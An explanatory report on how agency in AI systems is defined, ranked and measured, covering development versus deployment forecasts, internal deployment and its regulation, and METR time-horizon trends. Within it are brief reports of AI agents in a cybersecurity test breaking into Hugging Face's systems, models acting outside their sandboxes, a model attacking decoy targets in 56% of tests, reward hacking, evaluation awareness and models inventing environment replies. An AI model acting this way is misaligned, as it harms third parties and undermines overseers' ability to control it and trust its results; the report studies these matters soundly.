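# Forecasting the rise of agency in AI systems, and whether to prepare for it early

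## What does it mean for an AI system to have more agency?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much they do by themselves. A spam filter sorts one message and stops. A coding assistant in 2026 can take a one-line request, read a company's files, change several of them, run tests and try again when the tests fail, without a person choosing the steps. Agency is the degree to which a system pursues a goal by itself. A system with substantial agency is called an agentic system, or an agent.

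*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), presented at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), argues that we should expect developers to build systems with more agency, and systems with more agency than those already in use to be deployed. Both forecasts require a way to tell when one system has more agency than another.

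Researchers still have no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that people apply the label to systems that call a tool, pursue an objective over many steps, or adapt their behaviour over time. It also notes that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own steps and tool use.

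Philosophers tie agency to intention, sociologists contrast it with social structure, and AI textbooks describe an agent as something that maximises a performance measure. Chan and colleagues listed four characteristics instead of adding another definition, and proposed that a system has more agency the more it has of them, particularly in combination. They drew no line between agents and everything else, which suits a forecast, because a claim that agency is rising can be made by comparing systems, without a threshold for what counts as an agent. They also chose the word "agency" to counter a common view that developers fully control what their systems do. In machine learning, developers set a task and a way of learning, and the resulting system can behave in ways nobody planned, even without a bug.

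### Models, training and scaffolds

Most agents today are built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By itself, the model only produces more text from a prompt.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it act in an environment and giving it a number, the reward, that reflects how well it did. Over many trials, the system shifts towards actions that bring more total reward. It can therefore learn to take an action that earns nothing now but leads to a better position later, which makes the method well suited to systems that plan.

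A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools together with the code that connects them to the model. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools. When the model's output contains a request, such as for a web search, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the output marks the task as finished or the scaffold reaches its step limit. The same model can therefore be used in a plain chat window or as the core of an agent, so agency is a property of the whole system.

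### The four characteristics

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it. A program that can act on "find out why sales fell" has much more of it than one that needs a list of steps.

Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world with no human in between. Sending an email is more direct than drafting one for a person to send.

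Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. An observer can therefore judge goal-directedness from behaviour, without first determining how the system works internally.

An AI system's long-term planning is the degree to which its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions over a long horizon.

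The list resembles what economists call a principal-agent relation, a parallel Chan and colleagues draw themselves. An employer (the principal) tells an employee (the agent) what result to achieve and lets the employee choose the method. The employee acts on the employer's behalf, perhaps for months, with information and incentives that the employer does not share. In the AI case, humans are the principals.

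Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, clicks on results, reads the papers, combs through bibliographies, copies what matters into a document and edits the text. A system with more agency needs only the topic. It searches the internet for related work and writes a review, which WebGPT, an OpenAI language model that could use a web browser, could already do in part. They note that the user would neither need to say which papers were relevant nor be able to.

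*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sketches a present-day research agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. A user asks it how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. In the most independent version, the agent drafts a plan, reads, changes the plan when it meets obstacles, settles on research questions, downloads government datasets, writes code to analyse them and rewrites its report several times.

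Underspecification is high because the request names no questions, data or methods. The plan is long, and its later steps depend on earlier ones. The choice of dataset depends on the research questions, which depend on the earlier reading. The agent is goal-directed in that it works around whatever blocks it. Directness of impact has grown least. The agent changes files on a computer, but its report has no other effect until somebody reads it and acts. Giving the same agent an email account and a list of clients would make its impact more direct without changing the model.

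### Capability, autonomy and consciousness

A very capable system can have little agency. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues distinguish agency from task performance and from breadth of skill, but they expect improvements in either to help a system act as an agent in some contexts.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned part of this distinction into a measurement. They asked how much of its ability a model applies to the task in hand, and defined goal-directedness as

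GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average score, R₀ is the average score from random actions, and R* is the best average score a system with the same abilities could achieve. A value of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one of their tests, the model must build the tallest possible two-block tower. It can measure the blocks' heights only with random error, so repeated measurement gives a better estimate. The researchers also had each model estimate the height of a single block on its own, and used its errors to simulate the tower it would build if it measured equally well when building. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17 and the model's real ones 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because its real towers improve on random ones by half as much as the simulated towers do.

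Most of the eight models the researchers queried in March and April 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. A weak model can score 1 by using all of its limited skill. Those models are now old, and the researchers excluded "thinking" models, which frequently made up the environment's replies, so the scores don't show how systems of late 2026 would do. The method, which separates what a model can do from what it does, still applies to newer systems.

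Autonomy, in the sense of operating without human intervention, is closest to directness of impact. Chan and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency using the example of a factory robot, which runs for long periods with no operator but stays inside the factory and affects only the product it is making. They conclude that such robots "are autonomous but do not have agency". "Little agency" would fit their own scheme better, and their reason, that the robot's effects stay confined, is not in any of the four definitions. The characteristics still imply that the robot has little agency, because a robot that repeats a fixed sequence of movements has almost no underspecification and no planning.

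Feng and colleagues use a different pair of cases to distinguish agency from autonomy. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs in the background all day without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. Compared with that agent, one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. They define agency more loosely, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, but the two cases also differ on the 2023 characteristics.

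None of this implies that a system is conscious. The 2023 paper sets that question aside. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), the philosopher Dung builds on that paper's list and describes agency along several dimensions of his own, none of which presupposes that the system experiences anything. He leaves open whether a system without experience could score high on all of them.

Other philosophers set a stricter test for agency. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack genuine agency because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. The dispute is mostly about what the word "agency" should cover. Under the 2023 account, the goal may come entirely from the operator, and agency depends on how much the system does with it, so a system could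 rank high on all four characteristics and still fail the stricter test.

### When one system has more agency than another

Combining the four characteristics into one number requires deciding how much weight to give each, and Chan and colleagues propose no weights. Under Dung's rule, which needs none, system A has more agency than system B if A is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. If A is higher on one dimension and lower on another, neither has more agency overall. Such a ranking is called a partial ordering because it can leave some pairs unranked.

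*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI systems from level 0 to level 5 on each of four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change in its environment), goal complexity and generality. It rates four systems as follows.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
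| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The rule ranks three of the six possible pairs. Claude with tools comes above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car comes above AlphaGo. The rule does not rank the car against Claude, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but can only drive. If we leave out generality, which is not among the 2023 characteristics, the car moves above both language-model systems, and only AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 remain unranked against each other. Some arguments about which system is "more agentic" are therefore about which characteristics to count. The levels are also the two researchers' judgements, and changing one level by a single step can create or remove a ranking.

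A forecast that agency will rise is clearest when new systems at least match the old ones on every characteristic of agency and exceed them on some. If a new system plans further ahead but needs a person's approval for each action, the forecaster has to say which characteristic has risen.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add graded levels. Their efficacy score combines the extent of a system's powers with whether its environment is simulated, mediated by people, or physical. A system with narrow powers in the physical world gets level 3, the same as one with middling powers that works through people. As a proxy for goal complexity, they suggest the number of steps in the plan that a task requires, compared with the number humans typically need for comparable tasks. Time horizons are a related measure that uses a skilled person's working time instead of steps. Underspecification is no longer a separate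 property in their scheme and appears only at the top level of goal complexity, although it accounts for much of the difference between a search engine and a system that needs only a topic.

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy alone, by the role left to the user. They keep the model, the tools and the request about generative AI fixed, and vary only the design:

- As operator, the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request.
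- As collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, keeps some tasks (in their sketch, the hypotheses and the data analysis) and can take over at any time.
- As consultant, the user comments on the agent's plan and tells it which literature to pursue, but cannot take control.
- As approver, the user steps in only when the agent needs a password or a decision confirmed.
- As observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

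This adds the point that autonomy is a design decision. A developer with a very capable model can still sell it as an assistant that asks before every step, so the systems in use may have less agency than developers could give them. The test that the three researchers propose fits this idea badly. It increases the user's involvement each round until the agent passes a set of tasks, then assigns a level based on how much help the agent needed. This shows how much an agent can do alone, which is close to capability, more than how much autonomy its designer has allowed it.

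The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) nevertheless uses the levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, and traces such scales back to a ten-level one for remote-controlled undersea work. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) drew on all three schemes to decide which products to list in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They required, among other things, that an agent reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, have write access to a computer and cope with underspecified instructions. Other criteria could be justified for a different purpose.

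### Agency and human responsibility

Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the agency of people. They argue that talk of agents makes it easy to overlook the designers, companies and workers that software depends on, and so makes it harder to tell who is to blame when the software does harm. Staufer and colleagues use this vocabulary themselves, but warn in a footnote that words like "agentic" and "choose" may mislead in this way.

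Chan and colleagues accept these concerns but defend using the word "agency" for AI systems. They argue that attributing agency to a system does not shift moral responsibility onto it. Courts can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, without denying that the employee acted. They add that people who rule out AI agency from the start will fail to notice when they are giving up their own agency to a machine.

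The reply works logically, but the cited evidence on whether audiences keep the two ideas apart in practice is thin. In one survey, respondents mostly held developers, not the AI, morally responsible, but the robots were fictional.

It can also be hard to decide who is responsible even when everyone agrees that responsibility lies with people. In a white paper, Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company running the service could have required approval for purchases, the user could have made the purchases themselves, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one person,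 company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. Deciding which one is harder when the instructions were underspecified, because no person chose the step that caused the harm.

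## Why is building more agentic systems a different forecast from putting them to use?

A company can build a system and keep it in the laboratory, or it can give its existing models to more people with wider permissions. Chan and colleagues therefore listed two forecasts. The development forecast is that newly developed systems will have more agency than earlier ones. The deployment forecast is that systems with more agency than those already in use will be deployed.

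For development, they pointed to technical obstacles that researchers had overcome. Before 2013, developers had applied reinforcement learning mainly to a few simple domains. By early 2023, DreamerV3 had learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, and Cicero had reached human level in Diplomacy, a board game that involves negotiation in ordinary language. The designers did not specify how to do either task. For deployment, they listed systems already in practical use. Google and DeepMind used reinforcement learning to control cooling systems and data centres, Amazon applied it to its supply chain, and Meta, YouTube and Spotify used it to choose recommendations.

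Some of the incentives that Chan and colleagues describe apply more to building agentic systems, and others more to deploying them. Researchers can win prestige by building a system that nobody uses. Profit depends more on deployment, because a system with more agency saves labour only when it does the work. Agency may also increase during development without anyone aiming for it, which Chan and colleagues call emergent agency. One of their examples is that language models reason much better over several steps when prompted to think step by step.

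### What would confirm or refute each forecast

Testing the development forecast means comparing successive systems, including any that only the company can use, on the four characteristics under the same conditions.

Chan and colleagues claimed that training larger models with more data and computing power would produce appreciably more agency, even without a major breakthrough. They didn't say when this would happen or how much agency would increase, and they said they were not predicting systems with significantly more agency than ACT-1 or Gato any time soon. ACT-1 was an unfinished system that purportedly could carry out tasks on a computer from a single text command, and Gato was a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and control robots.

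The best evidence against that claim would be several generations of larger models with no more agency than their predecessors. One such model would not be enough, and without a deadline, a defender of the forecast could always ask to wait for the next one. Attaching a measure and a date to the forecast would make it much easier to test.

Testing the deployment forecast requires evidence of how systems are used, including which permissions they have and how often people rely on them. A benchmark record isn't evidence of this, because a system can set one without having any users. Read literally, the forecast comes true as soon as a single organisation starts using a more agentic system. A more informative version would specify how many people use such systems and for what. The forecast would fail if, over a long period, organisations adopted only systems no more agentic than those they already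 had, or kept withdrawing the more agentic ones.

Of the objections that Chan and colleagues considered, slow technical progress would count against the forecast that more agentic systems will be built, while systems failing too often in use would count against the forecast that they will be deployed.

### How one forecast can fail without the other

Suppose, for simplicity, that agency could be measured on a single scale. Let B be the agency of the most agentic system that anyone has built, and U the agency of the most agentic system in use. Nobody can use a system that does not exist, so

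U ≤ B

The development forecast is that developers will build more agentic systems, and the deployment forecast is that the systems in use will become more agentic. If all development stopped today, the systems in use could still become more agentic until they matched the most agentic ones already built. Developers could also build more agentic systems for years while the systems in use stayed the same.

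A halt to training new models would not necessarily stop AI systems from becoming more agentic, because developers can also improve the scaffold, the software around a model. In 2023, the program AutoGPT chained together calls to GPT-4, an existing OpenAI model, to pursue a task on a user's computer without further intervention. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT plug-ins that connected it to Gmail and a web browser. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about "dots", always-on agents that run on its existing GPT-6 Astra model.

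Strictly speaking, a new scaffold around an old model makes a new system, so developers can build more agentic systems, and people can put them to use, without any new training. Widening a system's permissions can have the same effect with even less work, for instance when a coding agent that could only propose changes is allowed to make them in a company's live software.

Development and use can therefore move together or separately:

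| Systems being built | Systems in use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More agency | More agency | Researchers built recommenders that optimise long-term engagement, and large platforms put such systems on their live products |
| More agency | No change | In August 2026, OpenAI was evaluating Astra internally while its customers still had GPT-5.6 Sol |
| No change | More agency | On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing Astra, which it had already built |
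| No change | No change | After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training and some internal use of models with tools |

The two Astra rows describe the same system a few weeks apart. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that OpenAI was already testing Astra on 7 August. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI considered Astra substantially more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading model. The last row is only a partial example because it covers one company over a few weeks.

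Either forecast could be wrong while the other is right. If larger models stopped gaining agency, companies could still give existing systems more users and more permissions. Developers could also keep building agents for research, prestige or their own use even if customers refused to buy them.

The two forecasts are only partly independent. If development stopped for good, deployment could only catch up with the systems that already existed, and after that the deployment forecast would fail too. A system in use with more agency than any built before would confirm both forecasts at once.

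### From internal use to general release

A system can be "in use" at several stages. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish this from development, when the tool exists but does not yet do operational work. After internal deployment, the developer can give access to selected outsiders, such as security companies or trusted testers, and then release the system to the public or to anyone who pays.

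Chan and colleagues did not say whether their deployment forecast covers internal use. It seems to, because their examples include systems that Google and Amazon ran internally as well as recommenders that serve the public.

Companies usually use AI systems internally before releasing them to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) predicted that developers would first use the most advanced future systems inside their own companies. There is good evidence that this already happens. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. It also quotes Anthropic's statements that its staff used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 increasingly widely during late-stage training, and used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 substantially before release. Companies may never release some internal systems.

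Astra went through more steps. OpenAI required new alignment evaluations before internal use, then restricted that use for a period before letting staff more broadly use Astra as a coding agent. A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI first publicly warned about the model's abilities. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

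OpenAI made Astra generally available, but the public and a small group of selected testers could use it with different degrees of agency. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies the model's cyber abilities as "Critical", the company's label for a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI at first reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for the testers. It also added a monitor to the released version. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before it continues. If a developer's own software is calling the model, the task stops instead.

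Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares Astra's phased release with Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, whose capabilities had drawn regulatory scrutiny. Under a restricted release, a forecast that the system will be put to use comes true only for the organisations with access. Potential users can also hold back deployment. Semafor reported that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos the day Astra's release began.

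These gaps matter to anyone judging the development forecast from outside. Products on sale may be weeks or months behind the developer's own systems, and they often have fewer permissions. Kwon and Casper point out that, internally, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Internal systems may also be able to read private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Customers may therefore never see the most agentic version of a model.

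The two forecasts are also causally linked, because development speeds up when a developer internally uses its best system to write code, design experiments and analyse results for the next one. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment for this reason. A company could release nothing new for a year and still make faster progress because of the systems its staff use.

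### Harm before release

A system can do damage before it reaches customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the test was ExploitGym, in which models try to develop ways to exploit security flaws. On 26 August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

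Test designers normally keep directness of impact low by confining agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that some models have nevertheless worked autonomously outside their sandboxes, where their actions can reach the outside world although nobody decided to give them that access. The Hugging Face incident was therefore a harm from agency that neither forecast, read narrowly, would lead anyone to look for at that point, because the agents already existed but were not yet doing a job for anyone.

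OpenAI said that Astra played no part in the incident, and that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented it. If so, the harm came from running agents in a configuration that customers did not have. Testing a model or using it internally would then be more dangerous in one respect than releasing the same model to the public, because the safeguards for customers may be missing.

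The company later built a test based on the incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and added decoy targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and according to the change log of Astra's system card, an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The change log also covers evaluation awareness, the possibility that a model recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

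After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload individually. The company reported great cost and delays to its research. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety thresholds, also requires safeguards when a model with Astra's abilities is deployed internally, so those precautions no longer depend on a decision to release the model.

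### What the law requires for internal use

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. They also found that most of the definitions of "deploy" they examined could cover more than public or commercial release. Lawmakers have since addressed internal use directly, although the rules leave much to the companies' discretion.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and a similar law in New York go furthest. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain that SB 53 covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have stricter duties. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also publish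 a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation, so any promise it contains about internal safeguards is legally binding.

The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so its public transparency reports still depend on external release. Separate provisions require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper's main criticism is that nobody has defined "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. The state also receives summaries rather than the underlying test data, and the law provides no independent way to check them.

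The rules cover only some incidents. In Kodama and Chen's summary, developers have 15 days to report a death or injury from loss of control or from stolen model weights, a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls. A break-in at another company that injured nobody would have to be reported only if it fit one of the last two descriptions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is clearer about break-ins, giving its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Kwon and Casper note that the duty applies throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases it.

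New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and requires large developers to register with the state, so the regulator will know whom to ask but not which systems they run. The act also uses "extensively" without defining it.

Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. The strongest argument that it does is that the Act applies when a provider puts a system "into service", which it defines to include supplying the system for the provider's "own use" in the EU. But the Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system goes into service.

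Pistillo reads both exemptions narrowly. A model that a company trains only to study how neural networks work would be exempt, but a system that helps improve the company's commercial products would not. This seems the better reading, because an exemption for all research inside AI companies would cover much of the internal use that the Act's supporters worry about. The boundary is still hard to draw because a finding from pure research can end up in the next product.

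The proposed US federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a system left the developer's custody. Officials would also have to know that an internal system existed before they could ask about it.

Even under a clear rule on internal use, a system can change between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine one that a company assesses in January and then modifies throughout February, with daily training and new tools. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change seemed important enough to disclose. The EU code partly addresses this by listing access to additional tools as a possible reason to update a model's safety report, but the company still decides whether the change is large enough to matter.

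## How fast is agency growing in the systems being developed?

Since March 2025, METR has published the best-known comparison of older and newer AI systems on the same tasks, with models going back to 2019. It measures each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. By this measure, AI agents have improved very quickly. AI companies' records of their own research also show progress, but the tasks that agents complete reliably in that research are far shorter.

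### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes human professionals. It pays people who work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary mean would. When it has no reliable human times for a task, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

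METR then combines a model with a scaffold and runs the resulting agent six times on each task, and software scores the results. METR's staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended, and correct the scores where necessary.

A long task has to be one coherent piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A more typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

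Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. METR fits it against the logarithm of task length, so going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as much as going from 10 hours to 20. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds, H is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

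t = H × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/b)

The horizon measures difficulty rather than the time an agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go.

### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original task set, the highest at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Putting both values into the second formula gives 27 = 289 × 0.25^(1/b), so b is about 0.58.

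With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about a third. The curve predicts a success rate of 71% on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. It also gives a task length for any success rate:

| Success rate | Task length | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
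| 90% | about 7 minutes | extrapolation from the curve |
| 95% | about 2 minutes | extrapolation from the curve |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | extrapolation from the curve |

The seven-second figure is an extrapolation rather than a measurement. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scorer, even a perfect agent can only reach 99%. The extrapolation does show that a headline figure of nearly five hours can be far longer than the tasks someone could hand over without checking the result.

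Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that unreliability is the central weakness of generative AI, and a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address it. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects the same at higher success rates. That is plausible but not yet shown, and Opus 4.5 doesn't fit the pattern well. Its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models, even though its 50% horizon set a record.

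An agent with a 50% success rate can also be consistently reliable on some tasks and consistently fail on others. METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks belonged to which group could therefore get a success rate well above 50% by delegating selectively.

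### The series since 2023

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), a revision that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. All values below use the revised tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR tested after publishing the revision.

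| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

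From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by a factor of about 90 in 32 months, or one doubling every five months. METR's own doubling times come from a trend line through the leading models of each period, and they depend heavily on where the line starts:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year at the TH1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
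| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines their old estimates with new ones for later models.

Progress appears to have sped up since 2024, but part of the apparent speedup comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This made the trend steeper, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, and that it needs to define more carefully which tasks it wants to sample.

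A time horizon, like agency, depends on the scaffold as well as the model. METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, o3's estimated horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These shifts are well within the margins of error, but o3 and GPT-4o succeeded significantly more often with Vivaria.

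The most recent values are the least certain. To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks an agent usually completes and tasks it usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

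METR publishes these estimates only for public models, and it doesn't test all of those, so the chart lags behind the systems that developers use internally.

Even with these uncertainties, the series is strong evidence that newer systems can do longer tasks by themselves. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is well above GPT-4's and well below Opus 4.5's. Several generations of models with no improvement would have been the strongest evidence against the development forecast, and that hasn't happened.

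### Errors in the human times

The human completion times are the weakest part of the measurement. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data and allowed for error in each human time, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since someone who gives up on a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finished it. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

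The doubling times, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too. That factor cancels out when we divide a later horizon by an earlier one, so the growth rate stays the same.

This only works if k is the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler identifies one bias that could make k differ between them, though it can't be tested with the public data. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, whose faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. The horizon would then appear to grow more slowly than it does.

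Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems on the 228 tasks using a flexible curve. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

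GPT-4 was near the start of the flat stretch in 2023, and o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes, so much of the growth between them may have required only a modest improvement. Horizons then grew from one hour to 12 hours between early 2025 and early 2026. Longer tasks really are harder in that range, so Fithian's result gives no reason to discount the later growth.

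### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

By autumn 2026, METR needed harder tasks, and its 20 November update introduced a new generation of them, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than its earlier ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

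One such task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. This account is second-hand, and it doesn't show how close the best designs came to being useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is easy to provide for software because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Time horizons on coding tasks may therefore keep growing quickly while judgement improves more slowly, and a chart made only of automatically scored tasks would not show the difference. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and said that the weak results on open-ended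 tasks didn't surprise him.

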